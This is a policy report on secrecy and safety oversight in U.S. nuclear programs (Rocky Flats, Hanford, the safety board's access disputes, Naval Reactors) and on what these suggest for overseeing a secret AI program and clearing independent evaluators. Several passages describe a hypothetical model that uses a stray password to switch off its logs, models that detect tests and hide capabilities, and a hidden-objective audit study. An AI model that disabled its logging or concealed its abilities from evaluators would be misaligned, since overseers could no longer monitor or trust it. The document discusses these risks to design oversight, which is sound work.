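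The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs. On September 11, 1957, plutonium caught fire inside one of its sealed work cabinets, and the fire burned through the filters that kept plutonium out of the outside air. The public heard very little about it. After a second large fire, on May 11, 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, suspected that the fire had released plutonium. He collected soil east of the plant and found far more plutonium than fallout from bomb tests would explain. The AEC then admitted that plutonium had escaped, but said that most of it had come from leaking drums of waste oil, a problem plant officials already knew about.

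Twenty years later, on June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a bomb factory owned by the federal government, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offenses and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although some grand jurors said afterward that they had wanted to indict people at both the company and the department. An allegation that Rockwell had secretly burned plutonium waste at night did not lead to charges.

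Secrecy at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina seems to have kept even the regulator from learning about serious reactor incidents. In 1985 an employee of Du Pont, which ran the site's reactors, listed 30 such incidents since 1957 in an internal memorandum. Members of Congress made the memorandum public at a hearing on September 30, 1988. Senior Energy Department officials in Washington said they had not known about the incidents. Du Pont said it had reported them to the government's local office. If both were right, the reports reached the local office but not the officials above it who were responsible for safety across the whole complex. Officials partly blamed a habit, dating from the Manhattan Project, of treating any disclosure of an accident as a threat to security.

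### Experiments on people and the 1947 memo

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. The project needed this information to protect its workers. The doctors did not expect the injections to help the patients. The AEC had no reliable written consent for the first 17. The chart of the last patient, injected in July 1947, contains a signed note that he had agreed after hearing an explanation of the procedure.

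In December 1946 a medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients because it contained nothing that the rules protected. An AEC official overruled him in February 1947, writing that the report could expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit", according to the Advisory Committee. That July, a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory told the AEC that the lab's biology and health directors thought publication would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused. Its staff used the data to set plutonium safety procedures, while the main report was not available to the public until 1971.

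The AEC made the policy general in a memo of April 17, 1947, from Colonel O. G. Haywood to H. A. Fidler. Haywood wanted to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Such documents were to be marked Secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted the memo when it became public. The Advisory Committee found that staff applied the instruction even to routine checks on workers and accidental exposures until another colonel told them that it covered only experiments that deliberately put material into a person's body.

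Haywood's memo is unusual because officials rarely write down an improper reason for secrecy. It also predates rules such as section 1.7, as presidential orders did not limit classification to national security until 1951. The Advisory Committee found that the practice continued after the rules changed. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. In other cases, officials told researchers that information was unclassified but that they should still keep it from the press and public.

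Information about the experiments came out slowly, even after Congress had some of it. A House subcommittee's report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), described 31 experiments on about 695 people and got little attention. In November 1993 the Albuquerque Tribune named several of the plutonium patients. Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee two months later, as his energy secretary was opening the department's old files. The committee counted nearly 4,000 federally sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, according to the publisher's summary of its report, *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996). Most used very low doses of radioactive tracers, so the plutonium injections were not typical. After about 1950, officials very rarely classified the existence of such research.

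### How much of the harm came from secrecy

Production pressure, poor standards and legal protection would have caused much of the damage in the nuclear weapons complex even if the program had been open. Its history is therefore only limited evidence that secrecy causes accidents, though people who worry about secret AI programs sometimes cite it as proof.

Hanford offers the best test because its secrecy stayed the same while its emissions changed. By 1949 the plant's daily iodine releases had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. An advisory panel that the AEC set up in 1947 had concluded that the wartime level of risk was "no longer appropriate", and engineers added scrubbers and cooled the fuel for longer. No newspaper or court forced them to. The rush for plutonium had driven the releases, and once it eased, an internal review was enough to cut them. But within months,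 the same internal system suspended the cuts for a day to carry out the Green Run, without asking anyone outside.

Standards were also weak everywhere. Most federal pollution law dates from the 1970s, and the Energy Department avoided some of it for longer than private companies could. Until a federal court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984, the department maintained that the 1976 hazardous waste law did not cover its weapons plants. In 1992 the Supreme Court held in a case about Fernald that states could not fine the department for past violations of that law, but Congress changed the rule later that year. The contractors also had little to fear from lawsuits, because the government generally covered their costs, as it did at Fernald.

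General Electric also owned two ordinary factories on the upper Hudson River in New York, which released up to 1.3 million pounds of PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that build up in fish, from about 1947 to 1977. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker company buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste at Love Canal, also in New York. None of this was classified. Because open industry poisoned rivers and neighborhoods on this scale in the same decades, it is hard to blame secrecy for most of the weapons plants' pollution.

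Secrecy seems to have mattered more after the damage was done. After researchers found PCBs in Hudson River fish, New York closed the upper river to fishing in 1976, and General Electric stopped discharging PCBs the next year. This was shamefully late, but it came soon after the evidence appeared. Hanford's managers had similar evidence about the Columbia River in 1954 and said nothing. Secrecy also protected the legal immunity, since people cannot sue over a release they don't know about, and Congress is unlikely to fix a law if it doesn't know who is being harmed.

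The Advisory Committee concluded that the physical harm from the radiation was probably smaller than the damage to trust caused by the initial secrecy and the later failures to be honest. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reproduces the passage. The conclusion covers the experiments and deliberate releases, not the routine pollution from the plants.

The cleanup cost is a poor measure of the harm secrecy caused. The Energy Department's financial statements for the early 2020s put its environmental liability at more than $500 billion, with Hanford's share the largest. The figure estimates future spending on treating waste, cleaning soil and groundwater, and taking down contaminated buildings. It excludes money already spent, illness among workers and neighbors, and compensation. It also covers waste that any plutonium program would have produced, however open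 and careful. Nobody appears to have estimated how much lower the cost would be if outsiders had monitored the program from the start.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In September 1988, as the problems at Savannah River were becoming public, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to monitor the weapons plants from outside the Energy Department. The separation was only partial, because the board analyzes, investigates and advises, but the energy secretary makes the decisions. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a department presentation (Sosson, 2026), notes that the law still describes the secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants.

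The board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a technical staff that includes resident inspectors at major sites. Its statute requires the secretary to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board itself considers necessary. The secretary may deny a person access only if they lack the right clearance or do not need the access for their duties.

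The board cannot fine the department or cite it for a violation, but it can publish formal recommendations to the secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. These recommendations have sometimes worked. In 2009 the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at Los Alamos's main plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than a hundred times the dose in the department's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation, removed flammable material and strengthened the building.

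The Department of Energy rejected a 2019 recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) on the tritium plants at Savannah River, where the board was worried about the safety of workers near a severe accident. The board then asked for a yearly report on safety improvements. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for that report, according to the DNFSB (2026).

In 2017 the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed to the White House that the government abolish it. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites earlier assessments that the board had become less effective, largely because its members could not get along, and finds that it has since fixed most of the problems.

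### Disputes over access, 2018 to 2026

In May 2018 the department issued an order restricting how its staff and contractors dealt with the board. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported that officials told a public hearing the board would keep its access, but the board did not believe them. Congress sided with the board and narrowed the secretary's grounds for refusing access in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported that auditors concluded the order had kept essential information from the board and that a revised version had not removed every concern. The two agencies signed an agreement on access in February 2022.

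The same act also barred members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired, GAO notes. That restriction later hurt the board. The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum. Thomas Summers's term ended that October. The act allows members to stay on to preserve a quorum, but this exception didn't apply to him because the board had already lost its quorum, Exchange Monitor explained. Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, and her term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

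After a year without a quorum, the board also loses the power to issue formal recommendations, The Spokesman-Review reported. It can still give advice, but the secretary doesn't have to respond publicly. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department, and the staff have continued to review sites.

The dispute over access then resumed. In a memo on March 10, 2026, two senior department officials told managers at the sites to withhold draft standards and internal deliberations from the board. One of the officials, Greg Sosson, gave the presentation on the board's history a few weeks later. If managers believed that requested material might fall outside the board's authority, they were to withhold it and refer the request to headquarters for a decision. The officials reminded them that the board is "not a regulatory body"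 and that the department has its own duty to keep the plants safe.

The department has an arguable case on some points. Weapons sites contain many buildings that are not defense nuclear facilities, and officials may speak less freely about a draft if an outside overseer is in the room. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. But the next sentence of the law, which the memo leaves out, entitles the board to any information about weapons that it needs for its work. The 2020 amendments also forbid the board from publishing deliberative information, which would be pointless if the department never had to share it.

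On July 10, the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most serious in its history and listed eight explicit refusals. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's weapons agency, had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call, blacked out parts of reports from Nevada, and barred staff from meetings that plan high-hazard nuclear experiments there. It had also granted two facilities at the Pantex plant in Texas permanent exemptions from basic safety rules, then refused to hand over the technical reviews behind the exemptions, saying the reviews were for "internal purposes". Staff had to stop reviewing the electrical testers used at Pantex on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous, while NNSA considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject.

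By the board's account of the eight cases, officials called the material internal, preliminary or outside the board's mission, and never said that its staff lacked a clearance or that the material was too secret for them. An overseer can therefore hold every necessary clearance and still be denied access because officials dispute what its job covers.

The board's public reporting has also shrunk. In the summer of 2026 it stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. On August 13 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. The department says it is moving from checking procedures to checking performance, but the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent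 Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) described the changes as a reversal of the reforms that followed the Cold War. In a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the department's inspector general on November 20 to find out whether the changes had weakened safety and how much contractors had influenced them. The access dispute was still open in late November, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

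### Designing a safety board for AI

If Congress created a similar board for the example program, the board would have to work without the kind of outside evidence that helped expose the weapons plants. Plutonium had spread beyond the plants' fences, so Martell could detect it in soil samples. A model that switches off its logs in a secured data center leaves no evidence outside, so if the board loses its access, nobody else is likely to notice the problem.

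Congress would first have to decide whether the safety regulator could only advise or could also veto. Advice takes little time and leaves responsibility with the people who run the program, but they can ignore it. Outside regulators already have binding powers over parts of the weapons complex, despite the usual objection that no outsider should be able to stop urgent defense work. The Environmental Protection Agency must certify the Department of Energy's underground waste repository in New Mexico, and Washington State enforces hazardous waste law at Hanford. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all the department's nuclear safety. The department tested the idea in pilot projects, then dropped it in 1999, partly because of the cost.

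A limited power to pause the work may be the best compromise for AI. If the example program could not show that its monitoring worked, the board could halt training for 30 days, and the agency's head could overrule it only in a signed letter to Congress. This would make the agency's head personally accountable for the decision to continue. It would also give the agency a stronger motive to withhold information from the board or keep its seats empty, and the Energy Department has resisted even a board that can only advise.

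A board inside the agency would probably see more than one outside it. The Energy Department's assessment office completed a special study of plutonium core production requested in August 2025, and by July 2026 the safety board still had no copy. But an internal office reports to the people whose schedule it may delay, as the AEC's safety staff did in 1949. A board outside the agency would need a law that guarantees its members and technical staff places on the roster of any special access program that trains a frontier model. Copying the weapons board's statute might not be enough, because it lets the secretary refuse access to people who do not need it for their duties. In a special access program, managers could stretch that exception to cover almost anyone.

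The weapons board published routine safety reports for decades while handling nuclear secrets, so an AI board should be able to publish most of its findings and put the sensitive details in a classified annex. The agency would need to check drafts for secrets, but the law should set a deadline so a review cannot turn into an open-ended halt like the one at CAISI. Congress should also let members serve until their replacements arrive, so a president cannot disable the board by not nominating anyone.

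Congress would need several measures to tell whether such a board was being sidelined, because any single measure can mislead. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) reported that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months, but the board had lacked a quorum for most of that time. In January 2026 the DNFSB (2026) again had no formal refusals to report, but by then answers were arriving late or not at all. An AI board should therefore report its empty seats, overdue requests and unfinished reviews along with any refusals. It should also tell Congress when the agency changes its safety rules without showing it the drafts, and its staff should have the power to send these reports when the board has no members left.

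## Giving safety staff authority inside the program: Naval Reactors

The Energy Department also contains a secretive nuclear program that oversees its own safety and has a far better record than the weapons plants. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the department and the Navy, develops and maintains the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't license these reactors, and the board that monitors the weapons plants has no authority over them. Yet by its own account, the program has never had a reactor accident. It is probably the best available evidence that a secret AI program could keep itself safe.

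### The record and who has checked it

At the end of 2025 the Navy operated 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*). NASA (2003) found that the program had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years by 2003, each equal to one reactor operating for one year. With roughly a hundred reactors in service since then, the total should now be about 7,500.

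Federal rules allow a nuclear worker 5 rem of radiation a year. Nobody in the naval program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. In 2025 the average was 0.009 rem for monitored shipyard workers and 0.006 rem for fleet personnel. The average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

Radioactive releases are also small. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore every year since 1971. This excludes tritium and carbon-14, which are much less hazardous per curie. The program releases less than 200 curies of tritium a year, nearly all of it far out at sea, and less than 100 curies of carbon-14.

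Naval Reactors compiles all these figures itself, and its director approves the reports. Outsiders have checked some of the figures, but mostly long ago. In 1983 a federal workplace health institute judged the dose records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard complete and accurate. Congressional auditors reached a similar view of the program's laboratories in 1991. The Environmental Protection Agency published its most recent harbor surveys in 2005. States also do some monitoring, and the program reports that their results agree with its own. Most studies of deaths among submariners and shipyard workers found no link between cancer and these low doses, although one found a slight rise in leukemia risk.

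The program also decides how to present unwelcome figures. Its table of radiation injury claims lists 1,902 claims and 73 awards over its history. But since 2023 the program has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it considers the resulting awards medically unjustified. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128. The Navy may be right about the science, since 89% of those claimants had lifetime doses below 1 rem. Mueller and colleagues disclose the omission in a footnote, but a reader who looks only at the table will miss most of the recent awards.

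### One office, from design to disposal

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, founded the program in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. As he was retiring, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve its organization. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one technically qualified person in charge of naval reactor work in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director serves for eight years, unless both secretaries agree to shorten or extend the term, and has direct access to each of them. The job covers research, design, construction, operation, repair and "ultimate disposition". It also includes writing and enforcing the rules that protect workers and the public.

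Congress wrote the order into law in 1984. The current statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps the order in force "until changed by law", so a president cannot repeal it alone.

On paper, this repeats the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because the official who must deliver reactors also judges their safety. But a director who stays for eight years will probably still be in charge when a bad decision causes trouble, and one who is responsible for disposal cannot pass a problem to another agency.

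The director also has several ways to hear about problems. Naval Reactors keeps its own staff at each shipyard and laboratory, and they report to headquarters, not to local managers. When NASA visited, there were about 240 of these field staff and 380 people at headquarters. The heads of the field offices and the contractors' general managers wrote to the director every two weeks, and the captains of ships at sea wrote every three months. They also had to discuss any issue they raised with the responsible engineers at headquarters, which probably discouraged both unexpected accusations and cover-ups.

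Staff must report even very small faults. At a training reactor on land, for example, a student assigned to clean some fuses pulled out the wrong ones. The power dropped for a moment and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. Nothing was damaged, but the site still had to write an incident report. The contractor and Naval Reactors then had to agree on how to prevent a repeat, and the student got more training. Staff at the program's nine training reactors wrote more than 12,000 such reports between the early 1950s and July 1990. The program has also widened its definition of a radiological incident to include smaller and smaller faults. This keeps people alert, but nobody can judge the trend in safety by counting incidents.

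The program has no large safety department. Its engineers are responsible for the safety of whatever they design, and an important decision needs the agreement of every technical manager whose system it affects. Radiation control technicians have the authority and the duty to stop anyone working in a way that could cause a problem. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gain nothing extra by finishing early.

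Selection is strict. At least two senior engineers interview each officer who applies to run a reactor, and then the director interviews the officer and makes the final decision. A civilian shift supervisor at a training reactor needs a technical degree and at least five years of training with repeated written and oral exams. In 1991, a commercial plant could hire a shift supervisor with a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

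### The parts that were never secret

Most of the program's technical requirements are classified, and the program also restricts a good deal of unclassified information. But it has published yearly figures on radioactive waste since the 1960s. One practical reason is that its ships visit ports in more than 50 countries and dependencies, whose governments want to know that the reactors are safe.

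Naval Reactors has also had civilian nuclear experts review the designs of its training reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel, or the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff reviewed the early ones, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over later. The NRC once objected that a training reactor might release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors modified it. These reviews were voluntary, so a less cooperative director could have stopped asking for them.

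The most thorough outside check came after employees and others alleged unsafe conditions at the Knolls laboratory in New York. A House subcommittee chairman asked for an investigation in 1989, and GAO (1991) spent 14 months on it. The auditors invited more than 4,000 Knolls workers to contact them after hours at an office in Albany. They took their own air samples, and a nuclear engineer on their staff studied the classified reactor designs. They read over 1,700 of the incident reports and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel.

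GAO concluded that the allegations of unsafe conditions had no basis. It did find old chemical and radioactive contamination at several sites, and a serious lapse in 1986, when sailors removing asbestos worked in air that exceeded federal exposure limits. According to a summary of the testimony, GAO's witness told Congress that it was "a pleasure" to discuss "a positive program in DOE" after so many hearings on the department's problems (GAO, 1991).

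GAO also checked whether the program was using secrecy to hide its mistakes. Among thousands of classified documents, it picked out 11 that seemed not to need classification, and the program's classifiers agreed to declassify six. One of the 11 described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. GAO saw no pattern of hiding bad news, but it thought the secrecy had made the public more suspicious.

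### Thresher, Hampton and the exam cheats

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in the Atlantic with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Seawater then seems to have shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface. Some analysts think an electrical failure came first.

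Rickover's office controlled the reactor but not most of the other systems that kept the submarine afloat. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, and the Navy later told Congress that 14% of those tested were substandard. The ship sailed without ultrasonic tests on the rest. Within months of the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that requires documented proof of the quality of every part that keeps water out or helps a submarine surface. The Navy has since lost one nuclear submarine, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. It kept most of the Thresher inquiry's records from the public until a judge ordered their release in 2020.

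The example program could fail in a similar way. A safety team with authority over the model but not over the data center's computers might never have looked for the stray password that let the model switch off its logs.

Two later cases involved false records inside the nuclear program. In 2007 sailors on the submarine USS Hampton skipped daily checks of the reactor's cooling water for about a month and invented the readings. The Navy discovered this in a routine inspection, removed the captain and reported no damage to the reactor. In 2014 the Navy announced that sailors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on the exams that qualified them as instructors. The Associated Press later reported that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years and that the Navy was expelling at least 34 people.

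The Hampton fraud was fairly easy to expose because an inspector can take a new sample of a reactor's cooling water. The Charleston cheating survived years of audits because high exam scores look the same whether or not people earned them. It ended when a colleague offered the answers to a senior sailor, who reported the cheating.

### Whether secret programs can be safe

The comparison with the weapons plants is a strong argument that a secret program can oversee its own safety well. Naval Reactors and the weapons plants belonged to the same department, worked under much the same secrecy laws, competed with the Soviet Union and judged their own safety. Their results were so different that secrecy alone cannot explain what went wrong at Hanford or Rocky Flats. In 2003 the weapons plants' safety board praised the naval program's commitment to protecting the public (DNFSB, 2003) and held a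 hearing the same month to learn how the program worked. The Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003) records the board's concern that the department was the owner, customer and regulator of its own plants. Naval Reactors has much the same mix of roles.

NASA also praised Naval Reactors in a July 2003 report, citing the program's direct lines to the director and its habit of seeking out dissent. The agency had begun studying the Navy's submarine programs in August 2002, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. Naval Reactors staff had already attended 143 sessions of a seminar on NASA's Challenger disaster, in which managers had overruled engineers who warned against the launch. The study was less independent than an audit, because NASA's team relied heavily on meetings with program staff and a Naval Reactors official helped write and verify the findings.

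NASA also chose the program because it was already known to be reliable. A Navy speaker at the 2003 hearing described the two programs NASA studied as "both high risk and successful", according to the Department of Energy transcript. Studying only successful programs can show which features they share, but not whether failed programs had them too. The Soviet navy also ran its reactors in secret, under central military control, and had several deadly accidents. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 exposed its crew to so much radiation that eight men died within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten.

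These accidents weaken the case for secrecy but strengthen the case for Naval Reactors' methods, because they show that naval reactors are not inherently safe. The two navies also differed in funding, design and haste, so it is hard to say how much the American organization contributed to safety.

The American program had an easier technical problem than an AI developer would. Physicists understood reactors well enough to calculate their safety margins, and instruments show operators when temperature, pressure or radiation approaches a limit. The mission also changed slowly. When the sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf gave trouble in the 1950s, Rickover replaced it with a water-cooled one, the type the Navy has used ever since. An AI developer who went back to an older, better understood model would usually give up the capability the program existed to produce.

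Naval Reactors therefore shows that a program can keep its technology secret and still be safe. It is much weaker evidence that a program can be safe while also hiding its safety record, because Naval Reactors published radiation doses and let outsiders examine its designs.

### What a centralized AGI project could copy

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes internal controls for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress would create a board of technical experts that could block a large training run. The project would need the board's approval before and after the main training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever they gave the model more access. For each approval, engineers would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe) and win more than a simple majority of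 the board's votes.

The table compares these proposals with the naval practices closest to them.

| Naval Reactors | AGI project | Does it work if nobody can measure how close a failure is? |
|---|---|---|
| A director with a long term and legal responsibility for safety | A board with legal power to block a training run | Yes, though the board would have to decide on weaker evidence |
| Site staff who report to headquarters | Audit and risk teams separate from the engineers | Yes, if managers cannot limit what they see |
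| Technicians who can stop unsafe work | Any technical employee can briefly halt training | Yes; a false alarm costs little |
| Reports of very small faults | Reports at set intervals, after set increases in computing power and when listed abilities appear | Partly; staff can collect faults but may not know which ones are serious |
| Long training with strict exams | Board members with expertise in catastrophic AI risks | Partly; experts disagree about what the right answers are |
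| Numerical limits on radiation | Danger thresholds that trigger a pause | Not yet; tests may miss the danger |

The last row describes the biggest problem. Unlike a reactor, an AI model may be able to tell when engineers are testing it and hide what it can do. The paper acknowledges that watertight safety cases may be impossible for very advanced models, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Rickover could ask his engineers for a calculation before he approved a reactor, but an AI board might have to choose between stopping the work for years and approving a model that nobody knows how to assess.

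This uncertainty is also a reason not to copy the way Naval Reactors makes its design engineers responsible for safety. That works well when a measurement can prove an engineer wrong. When the evidence is ambiguous, people under pressure to deliver a model can easily persuade themselves that it is safe. The separate risk team that the paper recommends therefore seems wiser, and outside testers with clearances could check its work.

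The naval program has no equivalent of AI systems that do the project's research for it. The paper warns that if AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The paper proposes a hard limit on the speed-up, in addition to its red lines on AI systems' authority. The Navy similarly seldom runs its training reactors at full power. Less heat builds up at low power, so the operators have more time to correct a mistake.

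A speed limit is one of the more useful ideas to borrow because it doesn't require anyone to know how close the system is to failure. Managers of the example program could count the computing hours AI researchers use and the hours people spend checking the results, and slow the research whenever the checking falls behind.

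## Clearing independent evaluators and giving them access

Outside evaluators could check the conclusions of the example program's risk team, but they would need clearances, places on the program's roster, and enough access to find problems that its staff have missed or would prefer not to discuss.

### What an evaluator needs to see

An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished model may miss its most serious faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are a tiny sample and the goal was artificial, but in the example program's logging failure, too, most of the useful evidence lies outside the model's answers.

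Evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on, meaning the refusals and filters that ordinary users encounter, to see whether those protections hold. To learn much about the model's full abilities, they need a version without safeguards, because a refusal looks much the same whether the model can't do something or won't. In the example program, the protected version might refuse to touch the logs, while the unprotected version could switch them off in seconds.

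Neither version explains the model's behavior, but reasoning records, the text a model produces while it works through a problem, can help. If the text shows the model treating the logs as an obstacle to speed, the engineers have a different problem than if it shows a plan to hide a copied file. The records are imperfect evidence because the written reasoning doesn't always match what determined the action. Training details show where a behavior came from, such as a reward for speed, and whether the developer trained the model on the questions the evaluator plans to ask. Incident logs cover what happened in months of real work, including situations no tester thought of.

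Computing power determines whether an evaluator can find rare failures. If a model tampers with its logs in one task out of every 1,000, at random, an evaluator who has enough computing power for 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no tampering. With 3,000 runs, that chance falls to 5%.

The evaluator should also be free to choose the tests. Managers, even honest ones, will tend to pick problems their own engineers have already considered. OpenAI has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models since GPT-4. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator therefore needs access to the whole system the program intends to use, including its tools and permissions.

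Evaluators can also gather evidence by interviewing people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, interviewed key employees when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It also read a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team. Evaluators might learn from an interview that an engineer had complained about the stray password months before the model used it.

Even when evaluators have clearances and access, a short test is weak evidence of safety, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in real work.

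### The candidates

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is the obvious choice for a civilian evaluator. It has experience with models from several developers, and since late 2024 it has led the interagency TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The taskforce includes specialists from the defense, energy, homeland security and health agencies, so CAISI, which is small, can borrow cleared experts it could not easily hire.

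CAISI's leadership has been unstable, however. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would replace him. Fall left in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director. Ro Khanna's August letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), calls Fall's departure a resignation in one passage and an ouster in another. Khanna also asked the Commerce Department to justify removing documents about CAISI's testing agreements with companies and blocking its reports.

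Executive Order 14409 gives CAISI no role by name. The text published in the Federal Register requires the agencies setting up the classified benchmark to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but does not include Commerce among the offices that the NSA director must consult before designating a particular model. CAISI also lost two directors in four months, which leaves it badly placed to tell the White House that a favored program is unsafe, even if its testers are excellent.

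The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, founded in 2023, has cleared staff and knows how foreign spies attack computer systems. But it may not be independent, since the NSA could be a customer of the example program or even its owner. The Energy Department's laboratories have large supercomputers and scientists with clearances for nuclear weapons information. They are the best judges of whether a model can help design a weapon. But they work for a department that is building its own AI platform through the Genesis Mission.

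The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than a hundred technical staff, regularly publishes its findings and is outside the American chain of command. The United States can recognize British clearances, but American officials withhold many secrets from all foreigners, and a special access program could exclude even close allies. Excluding British evaluators would be a policy choice, since the two countries have shared nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement.

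| Candidate | Main expertise | Clearances | Independence from the program | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and its taskforce | Broad testing of frontier models | Some staff, plus partners' experts | Limited; the White House can replace its leaders | Limited since June 2026 |
| NSA center | Cyberattacks and theft | Yes | Weak if the NSA uses or owns the model | Mostly general security advice |
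| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear and other weapons science | Many staff | Weak if the department funds the program | Only after classification review |
| UK AI Security Institute | Broad testing, with a large staff | British clearances | Strong, but it needs American goodwill | Good for public models, poor for US secrets |
| Private evaluators | Deception, autonomy and evasion of monitoring | Probably few | Varies with funding and access | Good now, subject to redaction |

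A mixed team would be better than any one of these groups alone. Private evaluators could look for deception, laboratory scientists could check the weapons questions, and a government body other than the sponsoring agency could manage the team.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 704 of the committee's bill would direct the NSA center to offer private and academic researchers a test-bed for AI security research, including tests of models before deployment. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program for sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers. The test-bed could give independent researchers computing power and a secure place to work, but the committee's short description leaves open whose models they could test, whether they would need clearances,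 and whether they could publish. If the NSA chose the researchers, models and tests, the test-bed would add expertise but little independence.

### METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI

Companies have recently begun to give outsiders the kind of access a classified program would need to offer. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools that its own risk teams use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety information was too useful to attackers, or too commercially sensitive, to publish, so evaluators would study it privately and share evidence and conclusions.

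Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides which passages belong in them, EconoTimes reported. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

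In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

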